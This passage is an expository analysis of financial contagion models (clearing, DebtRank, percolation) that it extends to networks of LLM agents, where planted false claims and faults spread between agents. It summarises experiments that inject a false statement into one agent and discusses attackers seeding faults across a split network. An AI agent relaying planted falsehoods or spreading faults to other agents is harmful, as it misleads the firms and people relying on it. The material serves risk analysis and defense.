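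Agreement between the simulations doesn't establish that contagion is minor. If they all pass on losses only after a default, they will all miss the same losses, so their results aren't independent evidence. The Basel figure is more useful because it comes from outside the model. It suggests that counting only defaults would have missed most of that category of loss, which favors the second reading. It doesn't show that repricing spread from bank to bank, however, because many debts may have lost value for a common reason. The omitted losses are probably large, but it remains unclear how much of them contagion caused.

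### What the equation assumes about behavior

Ghrist and colleagues list a fixed network, complete knowledge and the absence of strategic behavior among the limits of the original model. The model therefore assumes that every firm pays all it can, at once, and that somebody knows enough to calculate the right amounts.

After A's loss, B has 19 and owes 20, so it cannot avoid defaulting, and under the equation it pays out all 19. A firm in that position might prefer to keep some cash and negotiate. In the model, B also pays C with money that arrives from A at the same moment, so the order of payments never matters. Calculating the 19 requires knowing A's remaining assets, C's ability to pay and all the debts among the three firms. A clearing house might know this, but B's AI agent probably wouldn't. No firm in the model sells an investment to raise cash, withdraws a loan, or waits to see what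 the others do.

These assumptions are easiest to see when there is no shock. All three firms are then solvent, so the equation gives payments of 30, 20 and 10, whatever their agents have heard about one another. But if A's agent reads a false report that C is about to fail and withholds the 30 that A owes B, then B has only 5 in cash to pay a debt of 20, even though no firm has lost anything.

If A's agent decides to wait, B gets nothing, even though A is healthy. The analyst can't reproduce this by giving A a large enough loss, because even if A lost all 40 of its outside assets, the equation would still have it pay B the 10 it receives from C.

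## Passing on losses before default with DebtRank

Suppose A's agent pays a forged invoice for 4, so that A's buffer falls from 20 to 16. A can still pay its debt of 30, so B and C lose nothing under clearing. But A can now absorb less further loss, so a buyer would probably offer B less than 30 for its claim on A. If B values its assets at market prices, it has to record a loss now. That loss shrinks B's buffer and makes B's debt to C riskier.

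*Rethinking Financial Contagion* (Visentin, Battiston and D'Errico, 2016) cites an estimate by the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, that four-fifths of crisis losses came from such markdowns, an even higher share than the Basel Committee estimated. DebtRank is a family of methods for calculating how far the markdowns spread. The basic quantity is a firm's distress, the share of its buffer that it has lost, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). A has lost 4 of its 20, so its distress is 0.2.

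### The original rule

*DebtRank* (Battiston, Puliga and colleagues, 2012) begins with the impact of a borrower on a lender, which is the lender's exposure to the borrower divided by the lender's buffer, capped at 1. B has an exposure of 30 to A and a buffer of 15, so the ratio is 2 and A's impact on B is capped at 1. B's impact on C is 20/25, or 0.8, and C's impact on A is 10/20, or 0.5.

A lender's distress rises by the borrower's distress times the borrower's impact on the lender. Each firm passes on distress only once, in the round after it first becomes distressed. It can still lose more later, but it doesn't pass those losses on.

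1. A's distress of 0.2 raises B's to 0.2, a loss of 3.
2. B's distress raises C's to 0.16, a loss of 4.
3. C's distress adds 0.08 to A's, a further loss of 1.6. A has already had its turn, so the calculation stops.

With the original 4, the total loss is 12.6. Battiston and colleagues stop after one pass because distress could otherwise travel around a loop of debts forever, and the calculation would count the same impact repeatedly.

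DebtRank is also the name of an index of how much one firm matters. To compute it, the analyst sets the firm's distress to 1, runs the rule, and adds up the distress this causes, excluding the initial distress and weighting each firm by its share of all lending in the network. A value of 0.5 means that the firm's default could affect half of the economic value in the network.

### Repeated rounds

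Stopping after one pass has an odd consequence. If a bank suffers a small loss first and a large one later, it passes on only the small one. Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2015), in a second paper called *DebtRank*, fixed this by starting from the balance sheet. In their version, when a borrower's buffer falls by some percentage of its original size, the lender reduces the value of its claim by the same percentage of face value. In symbols, for lender i and borrowers j,

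hᵢ(t+1) = min(1, hᵢ(t) + Σⱼ Λᵢⱼ[hⱼ(t) − hⱼ(t−1)])

Here h is distress, t counts the rounds, and Λᵢⱼ is i's exposure to j divided by i's initial buffer, with no cap. The square bracket contains only the distress the borrower added in the last round, so no distress is counted twice. A firm keeps passing on new losses until it defaults, and its creditors then value their claims on it at zero.

In the example, A's distress of 0.2 makes B mark down its claim of 30 on A by 6, which is 40 percent of B's buffer. C then marks down its claim on B by 40 percent, or 8, and A marks down its claim on C by 32 percent, or 3.2. This raises A's distress, so B marks down its claim on A again and a second round of losses begins. B loses 4.8 in the second round and 3.84 in the third, and defaults in the fourth. The final distress is 0.6 for A, 1 for B and 0.8 for C.

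| Rule | A's loss | B's loss | C's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Original DebtRank | 5.6 | 3 | 4 | 12.6 |
| Repeated rounds, no impact cap | 12 | 15 | 20 | 47 |

The three firms' buffers total 60, and the last rule wipes out more than three-quarters of that. Only the assumed rule changes from row to row, while the debts, buffers and initial loss stay the same. The cap and the single pass each lower the original figure. Repeating the rounds with the cap in place gives 18.3, removing the cap while keeping the single pass gives 21.2, and making both changes gives 47.

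After the forged invoice, A still has 36 in liquid assets against a debt of 30, so it could pay B even if C paid nothing. If nothing else goes wrong before the debts fall due, everyone pays in full and the loss shrinks from 47 to 4. DebtRank therefore measures a loss of market value, which may never become a loss of money. The lower market value could still hurt B, for example if B had to sell its claim early or fell below a required level of capital.

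Visentin and colleagues acknowledge that banks don't revalue plain interbank loans at market prices, and treat such loans only as a benchmark. The rule fits bonds and derivatives better. They attribute the gap between the models to what lenders know, since clearing suits cases where everyone knows the debts and the value of all assets, and DebtRank suits cases where they don't. They prove that clearing gives the smallest total loss of the models they compare, whatever the network or the shock. Clearing with default costs comes next, and repeated-round DebtRank gives the largest loss of the three. They conclude that supervisors could reduce losses by publishing better data in a crisis. That seems right in the example, since B would have little reason to mark down its claim if it could see A's 36.

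### The eigenvalue test

A loss that travels once around the ring returns to A at 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8 times its original size. A real network has too many loops to trace by hand, but the largest eigenvalue of the matrix Λ summarizes them in one number, the factor by which losses eventually grow or shrink each round as long as no firm defaults. In the ring, a lap takes three rounds, so the factor is the cube root of 0.8, about 0.93.

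Bardoscia and colleagues show that if this number is below 1, losses eventually shrink from round to round and die out. If it is above 1, even a tiny shock grows until at least one bank defaults. The defaulted bank then drops out of the matrix, and the number for the remaining banks may fall below 1, so losses can die out before every bank defaults. In the ring, the number would exceed 1 if C's buffer were below 20 instead of 25. Because the number depends only on exposures and buffers, they suggest that a regulator could track it over time without guessing the next shock.

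But firms can still default when the value is below 1, because losses that shrink each time can add up to more than a firm's buffer. B defaulted at 0.93. Each lap around the ring brings 80 percent of the losses of the lap before, so without a default, total losses are five times those of the first lap. A loss of 1 at A grows to 22.5 with no default, and any loss above 2 is enough to make B default.

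### What the rules gave on real data

Battiston and colleagues applied the original rule to the 22 institutions that borrowed most from the emergency programs of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, between 2007 and 2010. The Fed's lending peaked at about $1.2 trillion, of which these institutions owed $804 billion. The data included each institution's debt to the Fed, but debts between the institutions were confidential, so the team used their shareholdings in one another at the end of 2007 instead. They scaled these so that the largest impact on any institution was 0.2, a figure based on Brazilian interbank data, and then raised the impacts as the institutions' stock-market value fell.

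The average DebtRank was 0.08 early in the crisis and 0.52 at its peak. Many institutions could then affect more than 70 percent of the value in the network, though each held less than 10 percent of the assets. In a separate test, all 22 institutions started with a distress of 0.1, and the total loss was between 22 and 65 percent, depending on the period.

These numbers are weak evidence about how much the institutions could have harmed one another. The calculation kept shareholdings at their 2007 values throughout, so the rise from 0.08 to 0.52 came from falling share prices, which the method converted into larger impacts. Battiston and colleagues suggest that DebtRank could serve as an early warning because it rose well before the peak, but part of that warning was already visible in share prices. They also urge caution because their network is a stand-in for the real one, which is unknown.

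The European studies used actual balance sheets but also had to estimate who owed what to whom. Bardoscia and colleagues studied 183 listed banks from 2008 to 2013 and used the banks' totals to generate 100 possible networks for each year. When they cut the value of every bank's outside assets by 0.5 percent, repeated rounds of losses between banks multiplied the direct loss by about three in normal periods and six during the crisis. The banks with the largest impact on others were also the most vulnerable.

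Battiston, Caldarelli and colleagues (2015) stress-tested the same banks in *Leveraging the network*, using the original single pass and a shock of 1 percent. The markdowns between banks caused at least as much loss as the shock itself. They also affected banks that otherwise looked alike by different amounts. A standard measure of bad-case losses was 15 percent of HSBC's buffer and 14 percent of Intesa Sanpaolo's before the markdowns, and 28 and 22 percent after them.

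The approximate formula from Battiston and colleagues shows where the large effect comes from. Suppose a bank has outside assets worth 20 times its buffer, so a 1 percent shock costs it 20 percent of the buffer. If it has also lent other banks 1.5 times its buffer, and those banks have lost 20 percent of theirs, it marks down its loans by another 30 percent of its buffer. Under this rule, the markdowns exceed the direct loss roughly whenever banks have lent one another more than their buffers. Battiston and colleagues say that a default-only rule would have found very limited effects between the banks. A supervisor can use the exercise to see how much could depend on repricing, but it doesn't test whether lenders reprice this way.

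### A softer threshold

The weakest part of the rule is its straight line, under which a borrower that loses 1 percent of its buffer costs its lenders 1 percent of their claims. *Leveraging the network* calls this an approximation and expects the true curve to be S-shaped, with small losses having little or no effect. Bardoscia, Caccioli and colleagues (2015), in *Distress propagation in complex networks*, replace the line with a curve. A borrower with distress h defaults with probability

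p = h·e^(α(h−1))

and its lenders reduce their claims by the fraction p. When α is 0, this is the linear rule with repeated rounds. As α grows, small losses matter less, until only a default has any effect. Roughly speaking, 1/α is the share of its buffer that a firm can lose before its lenders start to take notice.

Running A's loss of 4 through this formula gives very different totals.

| α | Total loss |
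|---|---|
| 0 | 47 |
| 1 | 8.9 |
| 2 | 5.5 |
| No limit (only defaults matter) | 4 |

On the European data for 2008, the choice of α mattered just as much. A small shock wiped out almost all of the banks' combined buffers when α was low and almost none when it was high. Under the eigenvalue test, a network is now stable against small shocks if α is larger than the natural logarithm of the eigenvalue, so if the eigenvalue is 3, α must be above 1.1.

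Caccioli considers the soft threshold more realistic, and that seems right, because banks' share prices move every day without lenders revaluing their loans to those banks. But Bardoscia, Caccioli and colleagues left estimating α to regulators and practitioners. Until someone does it, an analyst should report results for several values.

### One framework for clearing and DebtRank

*Network Valuation in Financial Systems* (Barucca, Bardoscia and colleagues, 2016) shows that these models differ only in how a lender values a claim. The value is the claim's face value times a number between 0 and 1, which depends on the borrower's net worth and never falls when that net worth rises. Each firm's net worth is its outside assets plus its revalued claims, minus its debts. The analyst looks for net worths that are consistent across all firms, as with clearing payments.

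In clearing, a lender values its claim at face value if the borrower is solvent and at the recovered share if it is insolvent. DebtRank with repeated rounds instead multiplies the face value by the borrower's current net worth divided by its original net worth, or by zero if no net worth is left. The result for the ring can be checked starting from A's final net worth, which is 8 of its original 20. B therefore values its claim on A at 40 percent of 30, or 12. Adding its other assets of 5 gives B 17 against a debt of 20, so it has no net worth left. C's claim on B is then worth nothing, which leaves C with 5 of its original 25. That makes A's claim on C worth 2, and A's net worth is 36 + 2 − 30 = 8.

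Clearing values debts on the day they fall due, when everyone's assets are known. Before that day, a lender has to allow for further losses. Barucca and colleagues derive DebtRank's linear rule from the framework by assuming lenders believe that the borrower may still lose any amount between zero and its whole original buffer, all equally likely, and that a default would leave its creditors nothing. A has 16 left of its original 20, so it would default if it lost more than 16. The probability of that is 4/20, which matches the 20 percent by which B marks down its claim.

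Few lenders would hold such a belief about A, which has just lost a fifth of its buffer but has more cash than debt. More realistic beliefs can lead to smaller losses than clearing. Barucca and colleagues tested a ring of three small banks whose outside assets could rise as well as fall before the debts came due. Network losses were larger than under clearing for small shocks but smaller for large ones, because a badly hit bank still had a chance to recover. Visentin and colleagues' ordering therefore holds for DebtRank, but not for every way of valuing debts early.

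Better beliefs also require harder calculations. *Efficient Monte Carlo Valuation of Corporate Bonds in Financial Networks* (2026) notes that valuing claims in advance requires averaging over all possible future shocks, and that exact solutions often exist only for highly simplified cases, such as networks with few firms.

### Does DebtRank already include behavior?

One could reasonably say that DebtRank includes a form of behavioral feedback. Lenders mark down their claims in response to bad news, and the eigenvalue measures how strongly these responses reinforce one another.

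But DebtRank represents the response to A's loss with one formula that the analyst fixes in advance, and this formula omits other choices that B and C could make. If its contract allows, B could withdraw its loan, and A would pay the 30 out of its 36. B would then hold cash instead of a doubtful claim, and the total loss would stay at 4. If A's money were tied up, though, the same demand might ruin it. B could also wait for the due date and collect its 30. Or C could invest 4 in A, which would restore A's buffer. *Leveraging the network* rules out C's investment by assuming that no bank raises new capital or earns money during the crisis, so distress can only rise.

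Valuation models can include firms' choices. *Efficient Monte Carlo Valuation* describes 2007 work by Cossin and Schellhorn in which firms default strategically, although the pricing formulas in that work require large cash reserves. The framework of Barucca and colleagues, however, fixes the contracts at the start and doesn't model the strategies behind them.

Using a single formula for every lender is more plausible if their agents run on one AI model and value debts alike, but treating that formula as fixed is then riskier. If the agents all ignored small losses at first, as with an α of 2, A's loss would cost 5.5 in total. If they then all switched to the linear rule, the same loss would cost 47. An analyst can use DebtRank to calculate either number, but not to predict the switch.

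### Using DebtRank to rank firms

DebtRank's defenders reasonably argue that a formula can be wrong about the size of losses and still rank firms correctly. Regulators need such a ranking because the international capital rules known as Basel III recommend extra capital for systemically important banks. *Identifying Systemically Important Companies by Using the Credit Network* notes that researchers have proposed several network measures for finding these banks.

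The ring gives this defense some support. Under the original rule, the other two firms lose a total of 35 if A defaults, 28 if B defaults and 17.5 if C defaults. With repeated rounds the losses are 35, 28 and 25, and with α at 2 they are about 35, 25 and 16. The order is the same each time, though the rules gave widely different results for A's loss of 4. The order does change if the analyst weights firms by their lending, as in the 2012 index, which still puts A first but leaves B and C tied.

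Thurner and Poledna (2013), in *DebtRank-transparency*, simulated 100 banks that borrow from one another. In one version the banks chose lenders at random, and in the other they had to ask the lender with the lowest DebtRank first. Over 10,000 runs of each version, the rule reduced the largest cascades from about 80 banks to about 40, while lending between banks increased. The first default came no later than before, so the rule limited the spread of failures without preventing the first one. A simpler ranking, based on a measure called Katz centrality, worked practically as well. The simulation represents behavior through the rule for choosing lenders, and DebtRank only ranks them. The simulated banks always obey the rule, but real banks might try to get around it.

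Ranking firms by DebtRank can't correct for links missing from the network. M, the supplier of the shared AI model, owes the three firms nothing, so its DebtRank is zero. But a one-day outage at M would cost them 35 directly, as much as B and C would lose if A defaulted.

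## What the shape of the network can predict

Clearing and DebtRank both require the size of every debt. Researchers have also studied how much they can predict mainly from topology, the pattern of who has links to whom. The best-known results come from banking, where a new link usually divides a loss among more firms. A link between two AI agents can instead copy a fault from one to the other, which changes what the shape of the network predicts.

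### Cascades that are rare but wide

In 2010, the economists Prasanna Gai and Sujit Kapadia studied networks in which every bank had the same buffer and the same total lending to other banks. They drew the links at random, split each bank's lending equally among its borrowers, and assumed that a defaulting bank repays nothing. Caccioli explains their model as a percolation problem, a problem of finding when scattered pieces join into one large cluster.

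A bank is vulnerable if the failure of a single borrower would make it fail. Suppose a bank with a buffer of 4 has lent 20, split equally among its borrowers. With four borrowers, it loses 5 when one of them fails, so it is vulnerable. With eight, it loses 2.5 and survives. One failure can start a large cascade only if vulnerable banks form a connected cluster across much of the network. In the three-firm ring, B is vulnerable because it would lose 30 if A repaid nothing. C could lose all 20 that B owes it and survive, so a cascade that starts at A stops at C.

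As the average number of links per bank grows, the chance of a large cascade first rises and then falls. When the average is below one, the network consists of small separate pieces, so a failure can't spread far. When it is somewhat higher, the pieces join up while many banks are still vulnerable. When it is much higher, each loan is so small that few banks are vulnerable, and sturdier banks separate them.

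Large cascades, however, keep getting larger as the number of links grows. Just before further links eliminate them, a random failure seldom starts a large cascade, but any that starts hits the whole system. The bank with eight borrowers survives one failure but not two, which would cost it 5, and once a cascade is under way in a dense network, many banks have two failed borrowers. Researchers call such a network robust yet fragile. Caccioli notes that no statistic would distinguish a stable network from an unstable one in this range, so a long period without a crisis is poor evidence of safety.

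Unlike random networks of equal banks, real interbank networks have a few hubs with very many links, and a bank's counterparties often deal with one another. According to Caccioli, hubs make the system safer when a random bank fails and more fragile when a hub fails, while tight clusters make large cascades more likely. Guo and Yan (2025), in *Particle Systems with Local Interactions via Hitting Times and Cascades on Graphs*, describe a more general condition, derived by Amini, Cont and Minca, that uses the distribution of links and exposures to predict whether a small shock will stay small. This condition suits real banks better, but it requires exposure data, which removes much of the advantage of predicting from the network's shape.

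### Dense links absorb small losses and spread large ones

In *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) compared particular network layouts, using clearing payments instead of zero recovery. They assumed that firms are equal, that each owes the others as much as they owe it, that these debts are large relative to the firms' buffers, and that debts to outsiders are paid first. They found that dense links make the network more stable when losses are below a certain size but less stable when losses are larger.

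An example with six firms is enough to show this. Each firm has outside assets of 100 and owes outsiders 90. It also owes the other five firms a total of 100, and they owe it the same amount. Each firm therefore has a buffer of 10, and the six buffers total 60. One firm then loses part of its outside assets.

| Layout | Firms that fail after a loss of 45 | Firms that fail after a loss of 70 |
|---|---|---|
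| Ring of six | 4 | 6 |
| Every firm linked to every other | 1 | 6 |
| Two separate groups of three | 3 | 3 |

The loss of 45 exceeds the first firm's buffer by 35. If that firm owes all five others equally, each loses 7 and survives. In the ring, one neighbor takes all 35, absorbs 10 and passes on 25, and two more firms fail before the loss is fully absorbed. The loss of 70 is larger than all six buffers combined, so every firm fails in both connected layouts. In the split network, three firms survive because no link connects them to the firms that fail.

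The loss of 70 is the same size in every layout, but outside creditors bear 10 of it in the connected layouts and 40 in the split one, where only three buffers absorb losses first. Acemoglu and his coauthors judged layouts mainly by the number of failures, because a failing firm in their model has to abandon a valuable long-term investment. A regulator concerned mainly with depositors might prefer a different layout.

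Dense links can absorb a loss because creditors divide it among themselves. But if A's agent sends a false claim to five agents instead of one, each receives the entire claim.

### The outbreak threshold for linked AI agents

Nagaraj and Lee model faults that copy themselves across a large network of randomly linked agents, each with c neighbors on average. A fault begins at one random agent and crosses each link with probability q, independently of the other links. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) defines a similar probability for false claims, the chance that one agent's output leads another to treat a falsehood as a usable premise.

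Each affected agent passes the fault to about cq new agents. With c = 4 and q = 0.2, cq is 0.8. The first agent affects 0.8 others on average, and those affect 0.64 more, so the average outbreak reaches about five agents (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5), whether the network has four thousand agents or four million. If cq is above 1, each generation tends to be larger than the one before, and the outbreak can grow until it runs short of new agents.

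To find how large it gets, let S be the share of agents that a large outbreak reaches, and imagine deciding in advance which links will carry the fault. Each agent then has cq working links on average, of which cqS lead to affected agents. In a large random network, the number of links from one agent to affected agents follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance that it has none is exp(−cqS). An agent escapes only if it has none. The share that escapes is therefore 1 − S = exp(−cqS), which gives

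S = 1 − exp(−cqS)

This equation always has the solution S = 0, and it has a positive solution only when cq is above 1. With c = 4 and q = 0.5, cq is 2. Substituting a first guess of S = 1 into the right-hand side gives 0.86. Substituting each result back in gives 0.82, then 0.81, and the values settle at about 0.80.

| q (with c = 4) | cq | Share of agents reached by a large outbreak |
|---|---|---|
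| 0.2 | 0.8 | No large outbreak |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 31% |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 80% |

Nagaraj and Lee simulated 4,000 agents and found that, above the threshold, the formula was off by only about half a percentage point on average. Even above the threshold, a fault may die out early. The chance that a fault starting at a random agent causes a large outbreak is also S, so at q = 0.5 about one fault in five affects only a few agents.

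The table also shows how precise an estimate of q has to be. An analyst who estimates q at 0.2 when it is 0.3 will expect an outbreak to affect about five agents, when it can reach 31 percent of the network.

The formula also requires the links to be random. In a large ring, each agent has two neighbors, so with q = 0.9 the formula would predict an outbreak reaching 73 percent of agents. But a fault in a ring can reach only one new agent at a time in each direction, and it stops in that direction the first time a link fails to carry it. It reaches about 19 agents on average, however large the ring is. An analyst should therefore use the actual links where possible, rather than their average number.

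*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) shows that, even when agents copy faults, whether adding links raises the risk depends on how agents divide their communication. If each new link carries as much as the existing ones, cq rises with c. If an agent has a fixed amount of communication to divide among its neighbors, doubling c halves q, and cq stays the same.

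Links also let agents check their answers against one another. Niu and colleagues calculate that, in an example with 32 agents that are each right 65 percent of the time, an agent needs 16 neighbors to reach 90 percent accuracy by majority vote. When agents readily adopt errors, a network that dense can be above the threshold, in which case no layout is both accurate and safe. The calculation assumes that agents make mistakes independently, which is doubtful if they share a model.

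### Splitting the network

Nagaraj and Lee show that if an operator divides the agents into m equal parts with no links between them, an outbreak from one starting point can reach at most S/m of all agents. With cq = 2, the limit is 80 percent for one part, 40 percent for two, 20 percent for four and 5 percent for sixteen. The outbreak is just as severe inside its own part. These figures assume that agents still have c neighbors each after the split. If the operator only removed links, c would fall, and the outbreak might not start.

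Splitting a network limits the spread from each starting point separately. In a network split into four parts, a fault that takes hold in one part reaches 20 percent of the agents. Faults that take hold in two parts at once reach 40 percent, and faults that take hold in all four reach 80 percent, the same as without the split. An attacker could start faults in several parts at once, and so could a faulty update that arrives everywhere on the same day.

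The split must also cover every kind of link. Nagaraj and Lee distinguish technical links, such as shared login credentials, from messages through which one agent can persuade another. Suppose an affected agent reaches an average of 0.8 others through technical links and 0.4 through messages. Both numbers are below 1, but they add up to 1.2, which is enough for an outbreak that reaches 31 percent of agents. An analyst who checked only the technical links would have called the network safe. Adding the numbers assumes that an agent affected through either kind of link passes the fault on through both. If an affected agent reached 1.2 others through messages alone, an outbreak could reach at least 31 percent of agents even if the operator had split the technical network into sixteen parts.

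### Experiments with linked language-model agents

The threshold treats q as given. Experiments with real agents can show what determines q and whether the network's layout still matters once agents interpret what they receive.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, linked six agents built on GPT-3.5. They took 500 questions the group had answered correctly, made one agent give a wrong answer, and recorded whether the group's final answer became wrong. They began with a full mesh, in which all the agents are linked, and removed links until only a chain was left. The chain lowered their index of one agent's influence by up to 19 percent. It also hindered the spread of useful information. When they instead gave one agent the right answer to a question the group had got wrong, the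 index was 10.5 percent higher in the mesh than in the chain. Moderately sparse networks gave the most accurate answers.

Niu and colleagues measured the spread of a false claim more directly, using six agents built on grok-4.3 and 36 fictional tasks. They gave each agent two, four or five neighbors and planted the claim with one agent. On average, 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 of that agent's neighbors adopted it, which is one-third in each case, so the threshold's c rose while its q stayed the same. They followed 12 of the tasks until the claim stopped spreading. When each agent had two neighbors, the claim reached 20 percent of the other agents, and when each had four or five, it reached 33 percent.

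The share of agents that adopted the false claim stayed at a third because of the experiment's design. Each agent saw a reliability score for its own information and one for the claim, and in all 420 decisions it followed the higher score. Only two of the six agents had information that scored lower than the claim, so only those two would adopt it. When each agent had four neighbors, the claim already reached both of them, so a fifth neighbor made no difference. The experiment shows that links determine who hears a claim, but it can't show how often agents would believe one without such scores.

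Dhayalkar (2026) reached a much stronger conclusion in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*. Using eight models in turn, he arranged 12 agents in a mesh, a ring, a star and a small-world network, which has mostly local links and a few long ones. Over eight rounds, each agent revised its confidence in a claim after hearing from others. Changing the layout moved the group's final confidence in false claims by at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. Groups using Qwen2.5-7B ended at 0.73, and those using Llama-3.1-8B ended at 0.14.

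Each of these models tended to raise or lower its confidence slightly with every exchange, and over many exchanges those shifts added up in any layout. But every agent had an opinion about the claim from the start, so the claim didn't have to spread through the network. Layout therefore had much less influence than it would when a fault starts at one agent. The models were also small, with at most 9 billion parameters, and Dhayalkar cautions that the findings may not extend to the largest ones.

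Mazumder, Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCollabBench*, varied the network layout and the model across 900 software and data tasks. They gave one agent a false statement, which influenced 17.7 percent of later responses with GPT 4.1 mini and 40.3 percent with Llama 3.1 8B. Layout made a statistically significant difference only for Llama.

Layout mattered more in tests of whether a marked piece of information survived being passed along, explaining between 7 and 40 percent of the variation, depending on the model. With GPT 4.1 mini, the information got through almost completely where agents had direct links, but on average only halfway in networks where several branches merged. The agent at the merge often kept information from one branch and dropped information from another. Such an agent is a bottleneck, and if it drops a warning, the agents after it will never see it. However, each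 layout had its own tasks, so some of the difference may come from the tasks rather than the layout.

Hubs also matter in networks of LLM agents, which agrees with the banking results. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) reports that false claims spread least in rings, more in full meshes and most in networks with hubs. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026), false content from central agents built on Gemini-3.5-Flash spread faster and further, while content from agents at the edge often did not spread.

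Overall, the network's layout mattered more than the model for whether information reached agents, but less for whether they accepted a false claim. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) found a similar division for leaks of private data. One simple layout produced no detected leaks with any of the four models tested, while leak rates in richer layouts ranged from 9.3 to 65.8 percent, depending largely on the model.

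Larger models aren't always safer. *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs* (2025) found that more agents in a hub-type network ended up with truthful answers when the models were larger, but in Dhayalkar's tests the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted false claims that the 3-billion-parameter one rejected. An analyst therefore has to measure q for the model in use. Groups of six or twelve agents are too small to test the threshold.

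### What a map of links can establish

A map of the actual links is good evidence about where a fault can travel, which agents are bottlenecks, and whose failure could reach furthest. It can also show which link is most worth cutting. Suppose firm B's agent reads reports from firm A's agent, C's agent reads reports from B's, and A's agent reads reports from C's. A fault crosses each link with probability q = 0.5. A fault at A then reaches B half of the time and C a quarter of the time, so it affects 1.75 firms on average, including A. If B's agent stops reading A's reports, the average falls to 1. If C's agent stops reading B's reports instead, the average falls to 1.5. The first cut is better for any q above zero, so the analyst can recommend it without knowing q.

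The map can't show how many firms a fault will affect, because that depends on q, which depends on the model the agents run on. If many agents run on one model and its supplier changes how readily it relies on other agents, q may change on every link at once. With c = 4 and no links added, outbreaks average five agents when q is 0.2 but can reach 80 percent of all agents when q is 0.5.

A fault in the shared model is a common shock, so it can affect agents that have no links to one another. If A, B and C stop reading one another's reports, a fault in A's own data no longer spreads to B and C, but a fault in M's model still affects all three.

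Even if the analyst draws M as a hub, the threshold formula can be misleading. Suppose 4,000 agents are each linked only to M. Counting M, the average number of links is about 2, so with q = 0.4, cq is 0.8 and the formula predicts no large outbreak. But a fault that starts at M would reach about 1,600 agents. If M sends a faulty update to every customer, q on those links is effectively 1, and the fault reaches all 4,000.

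## Adding time with dynamic and intraday clearing

Static clearing assumes that all debts fall due at the same moment. Suppose instead that the three firms' debts fall due at different hours of one day, and that no firm has lost anything. C owes A 10 in the morning, B owes C 20 at noon, and A owes B 30 in the evening. C pays A out of its own cash. At noon B has only 5 and is 15 short, because A's 30 won't arrive until evening. Yet under the Eisenberg–Noe equation, every firm pays in full.

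B is solvent but illiquid, meaning it lacks the cash to pay a debt on time. The outcome depends on a rule that static clearing doesn't need. If C accepts 5 at noon and waits for the rest, B pays it by the end of the day.

| Time | Debt due | Payments made | A's cash | B's cash | C's cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 40 | 5 | 15 |
| Morning | C owes A 10 | C pays 10 | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Noon | B owes C 20 | B pays 5 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
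| Evening | A owes B 30 | A pays 30, then B pays 15 | 20 | 15 | 25 |

The firms finish with their original buffers of 20, 15 and 25. But if the missed payment counts as a default, and default destroys 20 percent of a firm's assets, B loses 7 of its 35 and its buffer falls from 15 to 8. This loss is due only to the order of the due dates. If A's debt had fallen due in the morning and C's in the evening, B would have had 35 at noon and paid on time.

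### Carrying unpaid debts forward

Banerjee, Bernstein and Feinstein (2018), in *Dynamic clearing and contagion in financial networks*, run the clearing calculation once for each payment date and carry the results forward. In simplified notation, firm i pays on date t

pᵢ(t) = min(dᵢ(t) + uᵢ(t−1), mᵢ(t−1) + xᵢ(t) + rᵢ(t))

Here dᵢ is the debt newly due and uᵢ is what the firm still owes from earlier dates. The firm can pay from mᵢ, the cash left over from the last date, xᵢ, new income from outside, and rᵢ, what other firms pay it on that date. Creditors share a partial payment in proportion to their combined old and new claims. A firm that pays late defaults only if it still owes money at the end, which suits debts that must clear by close of business. *Clearing Payments in Dynamic Financial Networks* (2022) also lets firms keep operating after a first missed payment.

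As the gap between dates shrinks to zero, the results converge to those of a continuous-time version, in which cash and new debts arrive as a steady or randomly varying flow. *Banks as Tanks* (Sonin and Sonin, 2017) had already solved the static problem by treating banks as tanks with money flowing in and out.

Adding dates doesn't always change the final result. Banerjee and colleagues prove that the end-of-day result matches static clearing if each firm's newly due debts are always split among its creditors in the same proportions. The ring meets this condition because each firm has only one creditor. If A loses 36 before the morning, A ends up paying 14, B 19 and C 10, as in the static calculation. But B falls behind at noon and A only in the evening, whereas the fictitious default algorithm marks A as a defaulter first.

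When the proportions change during the day, early creditors gain at the expense of later ones. In the earlier case, B has 30 and owes 20 each to depositors and C, so static clearing gives each 15. If the depositors' claim falls due at noon and C's in the evening, the depositors get 20 and C gets 10. If C's claim comes first, C gets 20.

Banerjee and colleagues use an invented network of four banks, which together owe society 12, to show that the order in which debts fall due can change both which banks default and how much society receives. Under static clearing, banks 1, 2 and 3 default and society receives about 9.4. When the debts to banks fall due before the debts to society, only bank 1 defaults. When the debts to society fall due first, all four banks default, yet society receives more than under static clearing. A supervisor who counted only defaults would prefer the first schedule,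 although depositors would prefer the second.

They then fixed one schedule of due dates and simulated 10,000 random paths of cash flow that added up to the same totals. Society received between 8.12 and 10.20. Bank 3, which defaulted under static clearing, defaulted in only 3.6 percent of the runs, and bank 4, which did not default under static clearing, defaulted in three runs. The example is made up, so these figures show that timing can matter but not how much it matters for real banks.

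An analyst who doesn't know the due dates can still work out which firms will default or survive regardless of them. A firm that would fail even if everyone paid it in full will default under any schedule, and a firm that could pay its debts without receiving anything from the others will survive under any schedule. A is in the first group after its loss of 36, and C is in the second because it has 15 in cash against a debt of 10. B is in neither group, so only its outcome could depend on the due dates.

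### Debts that fall due in later years

Carrying debts forward leaves out how insolvency law treats debts that aren't due yet. *Interbank clearing in financial networks with multiple maturities* (Kusnetsov and Veraart, 2019) models short-term and long-term debts together. It follows British rules, under which a creditor whose claim isn't due for years can claim its share when the debtor enters insolvency, on the same terms as a creditor owed money today.

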